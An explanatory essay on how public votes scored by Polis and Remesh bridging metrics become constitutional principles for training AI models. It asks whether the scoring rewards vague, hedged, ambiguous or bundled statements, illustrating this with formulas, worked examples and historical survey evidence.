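# Writing statements to win bridging scores, and whether public AI principles become vague

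## How public votes are turned into rules for an AI model

Several projects let members of the public write and vote on rules for how an AI model should behave. A participant submits a short statement, such as "AI should be respectful", and other participants vote on it. The organizers then turn the most successful statements into principles for training the model. They can measure success by a simple majority or by a bridging score, which is high when people who usually disagree both approve a statement. The leading example is Collective Constitutional AI, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. The project trained a language model on principles that a sample of 1,002 American adults had proposed and voted on (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

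The worry about this method is that a statement can win broad approval by saying little. Nobody would object to "The AI should be good", but it doesn't settle how the model should behave. If statements like this score highest, and people learn to write them, the resulting principles may barely change the model's behaviour. To judge this worry, we need to know how votes become scores and how principles are used in training.

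### Polis and group-aware consensus

Polis is an open-source web application for collecting opinions from large groups. Its developers began work on it in 2012, and its best-known uses are public consultations in Taiwan. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. The organizers pose a question and usually write some opening statements. Each voter sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Voters cannot reply to a statement, but they can write new ones of up to 140 characters. Other voters then see these new statements, though in some conversations the organizers must approve them first.

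Few voters see everything. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the records of 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 332 participants, 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant. The software therefore has to find opinion groups, clusters of participants who vote alike, in a table that is mostly empty. It proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each participant a row and each statement a column, and records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It fills an empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and drops participants who voted fewer than seven times.
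2. It reduces the table to a flat map by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which the rows differ most. People who vote alike land near each other.
3. It divides the map into clusters by k-means, a procedure that assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre. It tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

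The software groups participants using only their votes. In a Taiwanese conversation about the ride-hailing company Uber, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation and cleaning, and the software split the participants into one group for Uber and one against.

The bridging score depends on how Polis groups participants, and it can vary significantly with the choice of groups, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a documentation page from The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis. Polis reported only two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations for which Gelauff had a count. The software builds each new clustering on the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

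Polis calls its bridging score group-aware consensus. For each opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a random member would agree with the statement:

p(group) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

A pass counts among "all votes", so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted yet, and keep a handful of early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. The score is the product of these estimates over all opinion groups:

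group-aware consensus = p(group 1) × p(group 2) × … × p(group k)

The result lies between 0 and 1. If one group approves at a rate of only 0.1, the score cannot exceed 0.1, however many people in the other groups approve. The developers chose a product to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement that 70 to 80 percent of every group likes will generally beat one that the large groups love and a small group rejects.

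Approval also matters before the final ranking, because it affects which statements people see. Polis picks the next statement for a voter at random, with weights that favour new statements, statements that separate the groups, and statements with a high rate of agreement. Gelauff calculated that after ten votes, all else equal, a statement everybody agreed with has 121 times the weight of one everybody disagreed with. (The estimated approval rates are 11/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 11, and the formula squares it.) Until January 2018 Polis gave every statement the same weight, and a software bug brought equal weights back between March 2025 and July 2026. In conversations held while the weighting was in force, people who looked at others' statements before writing their own were more likely to see statements with high agreement.

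### Remesh and max-min agreement

Remesh is a platform where a moderator asks a group open-ended questions. Participants write answers and then vote on a sample of each other's. Nobody can rate hundreds or thousands of answers, so a statistical model predicts the missing votes. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used Remesh to develop guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

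Organizers who use Remesh usually fix the groups in advance. Konya and colleagues grouped people by age, gender, religion, race and political party; in a peacebuilding dialogue the groups might be Israelis and Palestinians. The bridging score, max-min agreement, is the approval rate in the least favourable group:

max-min agreement = the smallest of a(group 1), a(group 2), …, a(group k)

where a(group) is the share of the group that agrees. The name comes from the way organizers use the score: they look for the statements whose minimum is as large as possible.

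If 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of another approve a statement, its group-aware consensus is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, ignoring a small correction for early votes, and its max-min agreement is 0.6. If the first group becomes unanimous, the product rises to 0.6 and the minimum stays at 0.6. A writer can therefore raise the product by gaining approval in any group, but can raise the minimum only by gaining approval in the group that approves least.

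The two scores can rank statements in opposite orders. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues give the example of a population split 70 to 30, where 60 percent of all people approve a statement. If both groups approve at the same rate, the product used by Polis is 0.36 and the minimum used by Remesh is 0.6. If the whole smaller group approves but only three-sevenths of the larger one does, both scores are about 0.43. Polis would therefore rank the second pattern higher, and Remesh the first. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 80 percent of every group approves, the product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, while the minimum is 0.8 in both cases. A given value of group-aware consensus, the Polis score, therefore means little outside the conversation it came from. Blair and colleagues object that both platforms rely on a single division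 into groups, and propose newer scores that average over many divisions.

### What a constitution does in training

A constitution here is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model. Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. The model being trained produces two responses to the same request, and a language model picks the one that better fits one principle from the list. The developer uses many of these choices to train a scoring model, then trains the original model to produce responses that score well.

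The principles therefore need a particular form, typically "Choose the response that is more X". Huang and colleagues found that participants more easily understood general statements about what the AI should do, so they collected those and reworded them afterwards. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Suppose a user asks whether a weak short story is ready to send to a publisher. One response praises the effort and suggests a few changes, while the other says plainly that the story is not ready and explains why. The principle about respect could favour either response, depending on whether the comparing model interprets respect as gentleness or candour. The principle "Choose the response that is most honest about the story's faults" would favour the second. A principle affects training only where it favours one response over another,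 and it pushes the model in a steady direction only if it does so consistently.

### The worry, in four claims

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. A bridging score is meant to measure common ground. Once writers know that high-scoring statements become rules, they may be able to raise a statement's score either by finding common ground or by choosing wording that nobody will vote against.

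Connor (2026) raises this worry in *Computing consensus*, a linguistic anthropology study of Polis. She warns of "illusions of consensus", generic statements that many people accept and that give a group the impression of agreement without any substance it could act on. Her examples come from an experiment in which the developers of Polis asked Anthropic's model Claude to write statements likely to win consensus in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One result included the line "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents never voted on it. They had voted on statements by human writers, and the ones with the best ratio of agree to disagree votes were mostly concrete, such as calls for cheaper internet, better traffic flow on Scottsville Road, and officials who abstain from voting on projects they have ties to. Connor's vague examples therefore show what a language model wrote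 when asked for consensus, and her evidence on what people voted for counts against the worry.

It helps to break the worry into claims that can be tested separately:

1. Bridging scores cannot tell shared substance from empty agreement.
2. Vague statements win more support across groups than specific ones.
3. Writers and organizers learn this and adapt.
4. The principles that result do not guide a model.

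The claim about the scores is nearly true by construction, because both formulas contain only approval rates. Small and colleagues point out that Polis does no language processing, and that its method would work just as well on pictures or sound recordings. In the Uber conversation, both camps supported a definite rule, compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Both also regarded safety as a top priority, which leaves nearly every question of policy open. The formula could not rank the insurance rule higher for being more specific. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) adds that approval means more on matters that are salient in the discussion. Neither score records salience, though Small and colleagues planned to let voters mark a statement as important to them. How much harm this does depends on the voters, who do read the statements and may disagree with or pass on those they find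 empty.

Whether vague wording wins more support depends on those voters. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) explain that ambiguous wording could help people agree on a policy by postponing their dispute until the policy has to be applied to a case. They tested this on two large public discussions and did not find the expected relationship. Wording does affect votes. In the Uber conversation, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. The milder version is also a different claim, and arguably a more useful one for a regulator, so a gain in support from rewording does not prove that the statement has lost its substance.

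The claim about adaptation concerns the people who write and edit statements. Gelauff found that 84 percent of the participants' approved statements won majority agreement, compared with 70 percent of the organizers' opening statements. Writers may have learned to please the majority, but the gap could also arise because organizers deliberately open with contentious material, or because the display order favors agreeable statements and distorts the figures. Gelauff leaves the question open. The Computational Democracy Project reports that participants' statements "tend to become more specific and practical" over time, which is the opposite of becoming vague. However, this is the developers' description of their own platform, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

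Finding out whether the principles guide a model requires looking at what happens when someone applies them. Konya and colleagues concede that policies ready for direct use often need "tighter" language than their process produced, with clear definitions and careful treatment of edge cases. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that different executors of the same constitution, meaning whoever or whatever applies it, agree only 73 percent of the time. That research reconstructed its constitutions from data on people's preferences, without a public vote, so bridging scores cannot have caused the disagreement.

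Evidence against one of the four claims need not count against the others. A score that doesn't measure substance does little harm if voters reject empty statements. Writers may make their proposals vaguer because they wrongly believe vague statements score better, and organizers may blur a sharp statement when they merge it with a similar one, regardless of what voters prefer. A constitution may fail to guide a model because people write about AI in general terms from the start. A model may also learn a good deal from a broad principle. To blame bridging scores for useless principles, a critic would have to show both that the principles are useless and that the scores, or people's efforts to raise them, made the principles useless.

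## Four ways a statement can win agreement while saying little

A critic who calls a principle empty needs some standard for how much a statement says. The usual one in philosophy is that a statement says more the more possibilities it rules out. The philosopher of science Karl Popper used this idea in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* to distinguish scientific claims from others, and wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain here tomorrow" counts as a claim about the world because it could turn out false, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fits any weather.

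The logicians Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, showed how to count what a statement rules out. They imagine a census of three people, A, B and C, which records only whether each person is male or female, and young or old. Each person can fall into four categories, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The content of a statement is the set of results it excludes:

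- "A is male or female" excludes none of them, so it has no content.
- "A is female" excludes 32.
- "A is male and young, and B is female and young" excludes 60. It leaves open only the four possibilities for C.

Joining two statements with "and" excludes everything that either of them excluded, while joining them with "or" excludes only what both excluded. A self-contradictory statement excludes all 64 results and so has the most content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this, calling such a statement "too informative to be true". Content therefore measures how much a statement says, not how good it is. A rule that forbade an AI model to answer any question, for example, would have a great deal of content.

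The definition also applies to rules, even though a rule tells a model what to do and a census statement describes a village. The responses a model could give in each case take the place of the census results, where a case is a concrete situation to which the rule may or may not apply. The content of the rule is the set of responses it rules out. In Constitutional AI, a principle "rules out" a response by ranking it below the alternative.

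### One rule written four ways

Many people would contest the rule "When a user asks whether abortion is wrong, the AI should present the main arguments on both sides and never give a verdict of its own." It forbids the AI to condemn abortion, defend it, or give only one side's arguments. Some voters would want the AI to defend a woman's right to choose, some would want it to defend the unborn, and others would want a straight answer, so all of them have a reason to vote against the rule. A writer who wanted their votes could rewrite it in four ways.

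| Version | Wording | What it still forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | "The AI should never insult people who ask about abortion." | Insults. The AI may give any verdict, or none. |
| Ambiguous | "The AI should be fair when it discusses abortion." | For some readers, any verdict. For others, treating a basic right as if it were open to debate. |
| Hedged | "The AI should generally avoid giving a verdict on abortion, unless the context calls for one." | A verdict that nothing in the context could justify. |
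| Bundled | "The AI should respect unborn life, support women's freedom to choose, and give accurate medical information." | Medical errors, and whatever remains of the other two demands once someone has decided which gives way. |

A **bland** statement rules out only what nobody in the group wanted. The version about insults wins approval by replacing the question that divides people with one they already agreed on.

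A statement is **ambiguous** when different readers take it to rule out different things, or when readers cannot decide how to apply it. Each reader of the version about fairness can choose the meaning they prefer and approve that. Bertrand Russell (1953) observed that people west of the Iron Curtain took "democracy" to mean that ultimate power lies with the majority of adults, while east of it the word meant military dictatorship by a small minority who called themselves democrats. Voters in both blocs could have approved the statement that democracy is the best form of government.

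Sometimes an individual reader cannot tell what a statement implies. In an experiment, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from platitudes to precise legal tests, and asked people to apply them to real campus controversies. One policy was "The university affirms its commitment to truth," and one controversy concerned a mathematics instructor who had inserted "nonviolently" into a compulsory oath of allegiance. A reader may fully support truth and still not know whether that policy permits the change.

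A **hedged** statement contains a qualification that makes it rule out less than it first seems to. "Avoid a verdict unless the context calls for one" has the logic of an "or" statement, because the AI can comply either by withholding a verdict or by being in a context that calls for one. People who would object to the original rule in some particular case can vote for the hedged one, because each of them can count that case as an exception. The qualification "unless the user asks for one" also narrows the rule, but readers can see by how much, because it is clear which responses are still forbidden.

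A **bundled** statement joins several wishes, so that each reader approves a different part. Joining them with "and" gives the statement more content on paper than any one of them alone, but the wishes can conflict when someone applies it. Suppose a woman asks the AI where she can get an abortion. Some people would say that answering shows no respect for unborn life, and that refusing fails to support her freedom to choose. If both are right, the rule forbids both responses, and whoever applies it has to drop one of the demands with no guidance on which. Dong and colleagues point to the same fault in phrases such as "ensure safety while preserving individual liberty", which name two goals and give neither priority.

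Bundling raises approval only if voters reward the part they like more than they punish the part they dislike. If voters rejected any statement with a clause they objected to, a bundle would score worse than its parts. Some bundles are also easy to apply. Dong and colleagues consider a statement that the government should invest more in renewable energy while keeping energy bills affordable for low-income households. They would rate its ambiguity only 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, because most government actions are easy to classify. For example, a new solar subsidy fits the statement, and a cut in renewable funding does not.

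One statement can belong to several of these kinds. Another of the speech policies commits the university to a "diverse, inclusive, and welcoming learning environment". This combines three goals that hardly anyone would oppose, and readers will disagree about which speakers make a campus less welcoming.

### Uncontroversial rules that still forbid something

Nearly everybody would approve of the statement "The AI should never endorse torture," and in most groups it fits the definition of a bland statement. But it still rules something out, so blandness and lack of content are different faults. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's notion of relative content helps to distinguish them. A statement's relative content is what it excludes beyond what some other statement already excludes. If the other statement lists everything the voters already accept, the ban on endorsing torture excludes nothing more.

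A developer starts instead from what the model already does. Suppose a user describes a bomb that is about to explode and asks the model to agree that the police should torture the suspect. If the model sometimes agrees, a ban on endorsing torture would change its behaviour, even if the people who voted for the ban thought it was obvious. If the model already refuses every time, the ban would change nothing now, though it may still be worth writing down in case a later version agrees. To find out whether a bland principle is useless, people therefore have to check how the model behaves, because they can't tell from the votes.

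Blandness also depends on who is in the group. If a few people join who would accept torture to stop a bomb, the same sentence is no longer bland. But a list of only bland statements cannot help with any question on which the voters disagreed, and those questions were presumably the reason to hold a vote.

### Wording that sounds vague and wording that is hard to apply

Dong and colleagues distinguish surface ambiguity, which is how vague a policy seems when read on its own, from operational ambiguity, which is the disagreement that arises when different people apply it to cases. They use this distinction to argue against looking for vague words as a way to find ambiguous statements.

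One of their examples is a rule that all new commercial developments must achieve net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion. The rule sounds precise, but it leaves open whether a developer can comply by paying for a forest in another country, whether tenants' emissions count, and whether a building with shops on the ground floor and flats above them is a commercial development. An environmental campaigner and a property developer could answer these questions differently and both defend their answers from the text. By contrast, a rule that raises the state pension age from 66 to 68, starting in 2028 and with no exceptions, may provoke fierce opposition, but its opponents and supporters would agree about whom it affects.

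Dong and colleagues describe how to construct two policies, four cases and two groups of readers so that the policy with more surface ambiguity has less operational ambiguity. That policy sounds vague but depends on a feature of the cases that both groups recognize alike. The other sounds concrete but depends on a term that the groups interpret differently. The four cases cover every combination of the two features.

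Two rules about unwanted pregnancy fit their pattern. The vague-sounding rule is "The AI should speak with warmth and decency to anyone facing an unwanted pregnancy." The concrete-sounding rule is "The AI must put the rights of the most vulnerable person first." Group 1 thinks the most vulnerable person is the pregnant woman, and Group 2 thinks it is the unborn child.

| The AI's response to the woman | Warmth rule, Group 1 | Warmth rule, Group 2 | Rights rule, Group 1 | Rights rule, Group 2 |
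|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly gives her a clinic's address | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Gives her the address and mocks her | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Kindly urges her to continue the pregnancy | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Urges her to continue and mocks her | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The groups agree about the warmth rule in all four cases and about the rights rule in none. Dong and colleagues designed the cases to produce this pattern, so it shows that a rule can have one kind of ambiguity without the other, but not how often this happens in real public votes.

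The warmth rule is easy to apply but bland. It forbids mockery, which neither group wanted, and permits both things the groups disagree about, the clinic's address and the plea to continue. It would therefore score well on any measure based on readers' disagreement over cases, including Dong and colleagues' DELTA score. An organizer who removed every ambiguous statement from a list could be left with clear rules that don't settle anything people disagree about.

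### Common ground and pseudo-agreement

Two groups that approve the same ambiguous statement may only appear to agree. The philosopher Arne Naess (2005) discusses this problem in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, a chapter of his selected works. Pseudo-agreement occurs when one person makes a claim and another says "yes" or nods, but has accepted a different claim from the one the speaker meant. Naess's remedy was to make the sentence more precise, which he defined as allowing fewer interpretations. This can help even if some ambiguity remains.

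Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, gives an example with higher stakes. Two prime ministers are discussing recent events in a third country, and one says the events demand "a strong signal from us". The other agrees, but the first has economic benefits in mind and the second has sanctions. Koch distinguishes agreement, in which people hold matching attitudes, from accord, in which they merely express matching attitudes. He argues that accord without agreement harms joint action because each side prepares for something different.

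In these terms, a vote on Polis or Remesh records accord, and a bridging score measures how widely that accord extends across groups. Polis voters cannot reply to each other, so they have little chance of noticing that they approved different things, whereas two people in conversation may discover such a mistake when one of them draws a conclusion that surprises the other.

Such misunderstandings matter more in the stronger form of Koch's definition, where the two parties mean conflicting things, than in the weaker form, where they only mean different things. If one voter takes "fair" to require arguments from both sides and another takes it to require a polite tone, the AI can satisfy both. It can't do so if one voter thinks fairness rules out any verdict on abortion and another thinks it requires one.

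The obvious test is to show voters some cases after they have approved a statement. If members of both groups also agree on what the rule forbids, they agree on more than its wording. If they classify the same response differently because they read a word differently, their agreement was at least partly pseudo-agreement. Voters may also understand the rule in the same way, approve it sincerely, and then reject what follows from it.

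### Agreement on principles and division over their applications

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, documented something close to that last possibility. Political theorists of the time often held that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg, both at Florida State University, set out to see how much agreement there was. They drew a random sample of one percent of the registered voters in each of two university towns, Ann Arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida. Interviewers asked the voters whether they agreed with five general principles:

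- Democracy is the best form of government.
- A majority vote should decide who holds public office.
- Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy.
- The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions.
- Those who are outvoted should be allowed to try to persuade the majority.

Agreement with the principles ranged from 94.7 to 98.0 percent. The interviewers also read out ten statements that applied the principles to particular situations. Some were in line with the principles and others contradicted them, so a consistent voter would have to agree with some and disagree with others.

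| Subject | Statements put to the voters |
|---|---|
| Who may vote | Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum. Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects. |
| Who may hold or seek office | White residents should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office. Residents should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office. A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor. |
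| Who may speak | People should be allowed to give speeches against churches and religion, for government ownership of railroads and big industries, and, if they are admitted Communists, for Communism (three separate statements). |
| Who may organize | A professional body such as the American Medical Association has a right to get doctors to vote as a bloc. |

Agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of the ten statements, in either town or in the two combined. Prothro and Grigg treated an even split as complete discord, and any figure between 25 and 75 percent as closer to discord than to consensus. Six of the ten fell in that range in both towns. On four statements in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee, the majority gave answers that conflicted with the general principles. Education made the largest difference, but even the highly educated were far from consistent. Among them, 75.8 percent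 in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee rejected an equal vote for non-taxpayers in referendums on tax-supported projects.

If the two towns had been opinion groups on Polis, the general principles would have scored very well. Two groups that each approve at 94.7 percent give a group-aware consensus of about 0.90, while two groups that each approve at less than 90 percent score below 0.81. But the researchers chose applications that would test people's principles, and several were about Communists or Black candidates at a time of strong hostility to both. The contrast therefore doesn't show that specific rules always score lower than general ones.

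Prothro and Grigg considered whether the voters had understood the statements differently. Their trial interviews suggested that people understood the wording the same way but answered with different concerns in mind. On their account, those who would deny a Communist the right to speak were reacting to Communism and still supported free speech in general. If so, this problem differs from Naess's pseudo-agreement, because the voters agreed on what the statements meant but did not accept everything they implied.

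The explanation fits some of the statements better than others. Prothro and Grigg counted support for the doctors' voting bloc as the consistent answer under the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. But a voter could object that an organized bloc gives doctors more than an equal chance. Majorities in both towns gave the supposedly inconsistent answer, and some of them may have been applying the principle as they understood it, so the item may show operational ambiguity more than inconsistency.

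Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, challenged the theory and evidence behind both this survey and a well-known one by the political scientist Herbert McClosky, which had also cast doubt on whether the United States had a broad democratic consensus. The survey also covers only two unusual towns and leaves out everyone who had not registered to vote.

People's answers about specific cases don't always predict what they will accept either. In Tallahassee, 42.0 percent of the voters surveyed said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had actively campaigned for mayor, and white residents had not tried to obstruct the campaign. Prothro and Grigg concluded that many people who express undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them.

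The survey suggests that voters may approve a principle for a public constitution without accepting what it implies. "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions" has plenty of content, since it forbids silencing a Communist or a critic of religion. Many voters approved the principle but rejected those consequences. If a developer trained a model on a principle approved in this way, and the model applied it consistently, some of the people who voted for it would object to the results.

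## Why bridging scores peak at statements nobody opposes

In Ann Arbor and Tallahassee, general principles won more approval than their applications, partly because of how bridging scores are calculated. A score never falls when a statement gains approvers and loses none, and a writer can often gain approvers by proposing less.

### How weakening a statement raises its score

One statement is weaker than another if everything it rules out is also ruled out by the other, and the other rules out more besides. "The AI should generally avoid giving a verdict on abortion, unless the context calls for one" is weaker than "The AI should never give a verdict on abortion". Suppose that everyone who accepts the strong version also accepts the weak one, since it demands nothing they had not already agreed to. Then:

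1. In each opinion group, the approvers of the weak version include all the approvers of the strong version, and perhaps some others.
2. The approval rate in each group therefore stays the same or rises.
3. If no group's rate falls, neither the product of the rates nor the smallest rate can fall.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 people in one group and 60 of the 100 in another approve the strong version. The product of the approval rates is 0.54 and the minimum is 0.6. Five more people in the first group and 30 more in the second approve the hedged version, because they wanted room for exceptions. The product rises to 0.855 and the minimum to 0.9, even though nobody has changed their mind about abortion. Most of the gain comes from the second group, whose 30 new approvers alone would have raised the product to 0.81 and the minimum to 0.9.

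A writer can repeat the step, adding an exception for each objector until nobody objects. With 100 voters in each group, Polis would then estimate each group's approval rate at 101/102 and the score at 0.98, the highest possible with that many voters. Any other unanimously approved statement would score the same, however much it forbids. But where people disagree, removing content is often the easiest way to gain support.

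Ambiguous wording can raise a score further if readers assume the meaning they like. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other approve of a rule that the AI should withhold its verdict, and the figures are reversed for a rule that it should defend a basic right. Each rule scores 0.18, the product of the two approval rates. If everyone who likes either rule votes for "The AI should be fair," at least 90 percent of each group will approve it, and it will score at least 0.81. Suspicious readers might instead assume the meaning they fear. Dong and colleagues found no significant association between ambiguity and bridging in four sets of Polis data.

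The argument about hedging also assumes that people who wanted a firm rule will still approve the hedged version. Some may see it as an evasion and vote against it, but a few such votes would not make hedging a losing strategy. In the example, the hedged version would lose its lead on the product only if more than a fifth of the people in each group who would otherwise approve it refused to. (If exactly a fifth refused, the rates would be 0.76 and 0.72, and the product 0.547.) It would lose its lead on the minimum only if more than a third of those in the second group refused.

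Researchers who study ranking systems for social media have warned that a platform that measured its success by approval across political divides could improve its figures by promoting puppy videos, which may not improve political discussion. A moderator on Polis would remove a puppy video as off-topic, but would probably keep a platitude about AI because it is on topic.

Small gains in approval matter because most statements on Polis are already fairly popular. Gelauff counted 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, and 81.7 percent drew more agreement than disagreement. A writer who wants to rank first may therefore need to win over the last few objectors.

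### Scores that average over many divisions

Blair and colleagues designed their scores to fix a different fault, which is that Polis and Remesh rely on a single division into groups. They illustrate it with survey data from the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters could approve as many candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou was approved by 47 percent, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates because of how it happened to cluster the voters. Missing votes make the problem worse. When the researchers hid most of the votes in a way that imitated Polis, the Polis ranking ran partly opposite to the ranking from the full data, while their own scores remained stable.

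Those scores use every statement on the list as a way of dividing the population. To score a statement x, take another statement y, separate the people who approve y from those who don't, and see how well x does on each side. Then repeat this for every statement on the list and average the results. Blair and colleagues prove that a score must have this form if it meets three conditions:

- The score on a combined list is the average of the scores on its parts, weighted by their length.
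- It doesn't matter which individual cast which votes.
- Copying every voter the same number of times changes nothing.

In their example with six voters, voters 1 to 4 approve x, and voters 1 and 5 approve y. Statement y divides the voters into those who approve it (1 and 5) and those who don't (2, 3, 4 and 6). Half of the first group and three-quarters of the second approve x. The product of those rates is 3/8, and the minimum is 1/2.

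Blair and colleagues propose other ways to combine the two rates. Below, w is the share of people on the first side, and a₁ and a₂ are the two sides' approval rates for x.

The **p-mean** is an average with an adjustable setting, p, which can be at most 1:

p-mean = (w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the score is the share of all people who approve x. As p falls, the less favourable side gets more weight, and in the limit as p goes to minus infinity, the score is the lower of the two sides' approval rates, as on Remesh. Blair and colleagues used that limit in their main experiments.

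**Pairwise disagreement** counts the pairs of approvers who come from opposite sides:

pairwise disagreement = 4 × (a₁ × w) × (a₂ × (1 − w))

In the example, one-sixth of the voters approve x and are on the first side, and one-half approve x and are on the second, so the result is 4 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/3. The Hamming distance between two people is the share of statements on which their votes differ. Averaged over the whole list, pairwise disagreement is proportional to the sum of these distances over all pairs of people who approve x, and therefore to the *square* of the share who approve times the average distance between two approvers.

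The **harmonic variant** divides pairwise disagreement by the share of people who approve x. The result is proportional to that share times the average distance between approvers, so breadth of approval counts for less and variety among the approvers counts for more. Suppose 60 percent approve one statement, with an average distance of 0.45 between them, and 70 percent approve another, with an average distance of 0.34. Pairwise disagreement ranks the second statement higher (0.167 against 0.162), while the harmonic variant ranks the first higher (0.27 against 0.24).

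### Universal approval is still the maximum

None of these scores removes the incentive to weaken a statement. Blair and colleagues build it into their idea of bridging: if everyone who approves one statement also approves another, the one with more approvers is more bridging. They also note that a statement with nearly universal approval can count as the most bridging. They don't prove this for each score, but it follows from their definitions.

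The p-mean is an average of two approval rates, so it cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 when everyone on both sides approves. A statement everyone approves of therefore scores 1 on every division that has people on both sides.

Pairwise disagreement is the sum of distances between approvers. A new approver adds their distances to the existing approvers, and a distance cannot be negative, so the sum never falls. The new vote on x doesn't change the other distances, because people who all approve x don't disagree about x. Any set of approvers can grow into the whole population one person at a time, so no set can score higher than the whole population.

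The harmonic variant needs more care because a new approver also increases the number by which the sum is divided. Suppose x has k approvers and the distances between all pairs of them add up to T. Apart from a constant, the score is T/k. A new approver adds D, the sum of their distances to the existing k, so the score becomes (T + D)/(k + 1). This is at least T/k whenever D is at least T/k.

The triangle inequality guarantees that it is. If two people vote differently on a statement, a third person must differ from at least one of them on it. The distance between two existing approvers therefore cannot exceed the sum of their distances to the newcomer. Adding this up over all pairs of existing approvers, each of whom belongs to k − 1 pairs, gives T ≤ (k − 1) × D. So D is at least T/(k − 1), which is more than enough. (With only one existing approver, T is zero and the score cannot fall.)

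For example, if a statement has two approvers who differ on 80 percent of the other statements, its score T/k is 0.8/2 = 0.4. If a third approver votes exactly like one of them, that person still differs from the other by 0.8, so the score rises to 1.6/3, or about 0.53, even though the approvers are now less varied on average.

These results apply to statements that gain approvers without losing any. When two statements have different supporters, the less popular one can win. In data from the 2002 French election, Jean-Pierre Chevènement had 30 percent approval and Lionel Jospin had 40 percent. Pairwise disagreement ranked Jospin first, but both the p-mean and the Polis score ranked Chevènement first because his approvers were more diverse. A writer can therefore sometimes score higher with a varied coalition than with a larger, more uniform one, although a statement that everyone approves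 still gets the highest score.

### What came first in a Seattle debate

Blair and colleagues also compared the scores on a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements. Each score ranked a different statement first.

| Score | Top statement, in substance | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| p-mean (lower of the two rates) | No business, small or large, should be able to pay less than a livable wage. | 63% |
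| Group-aware consensus (Polis) | Customers will have to pay more, and they may start spending less and going out less. | 59% |
| Pairwise disagreement | Something must be done about income inequality, and this is "a good if imperfect start". | 72% |

Supporting the statement about a livable wage means rejecting an exemption for small businesses, which was a real option for a city. The statement doesn't set an amount, so a supporter could still think that $15 is too high or too low.

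The statement about customers is a worry and a factual prediction that could turn out false, but agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. A supporter of the new wage could think it worthwhile despite higher prices, and an opponent could use higher prices as an argument against it.

The statement about inequality begins with a demand that rules out very little, since "something" could mean almost any policy. It then calls "this", presumably the $15 wage, a good start. The word "imperfect" makes it easier for people with complaints about the details to agree, but someone who wanted to scrap the measure could hardly endorse the sentence. The statement is the most popular of the three winners and the most heavily hedged, but it still takes a side.

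Pairwise disagreement uses the square of the approval rate, which widens the gap between the statement about inequality, at 72 percent approval, and the statement about a livable wage, at 63 percent. For the livable wage statement to score higher, its approvers would have to disagree with each other over about 31 percent more, on average, than approvers of the inequality statement do. On the harmonic variant, about 14 percent more would be enough.

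One conversation isn't enough to determine which score favours vaguer statements. Only 15.7 percent of the possible votes were available, and both Polis and the participants' own choices affected which ones were missing, so Blair and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. The comparison does show that a statement can rank first without being a truism. A unanimously approved statement would have beaten the winners on both new scores, so no statement on the list had unanimous approval among the available votes.

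### Whether voters and Polis can hold truisms back

Voters can keep a truism from winning by disagreeing with it or, on Polis, just by passing. If 70 percent of each group agree with "The AI should be good" and the other 30 percent pass, the statement scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It then loses to the contested rule, which scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

This safeguard depends on how the formula counts a pass. One suggestion for changing Polis is to count a pass as, for example, half a disagreement, on the reasonable ground that someone who passes has not rejected the statement. The truism's approval rate in each group would then be 70/85, and its score about 0.68. For incomplete data, Blair and colleagues use estimates that count only approvals and disapprovals and treat a skipped statement as a missing vote. An organizer who entered passes as missing votes would record unanimous approval for the truism.

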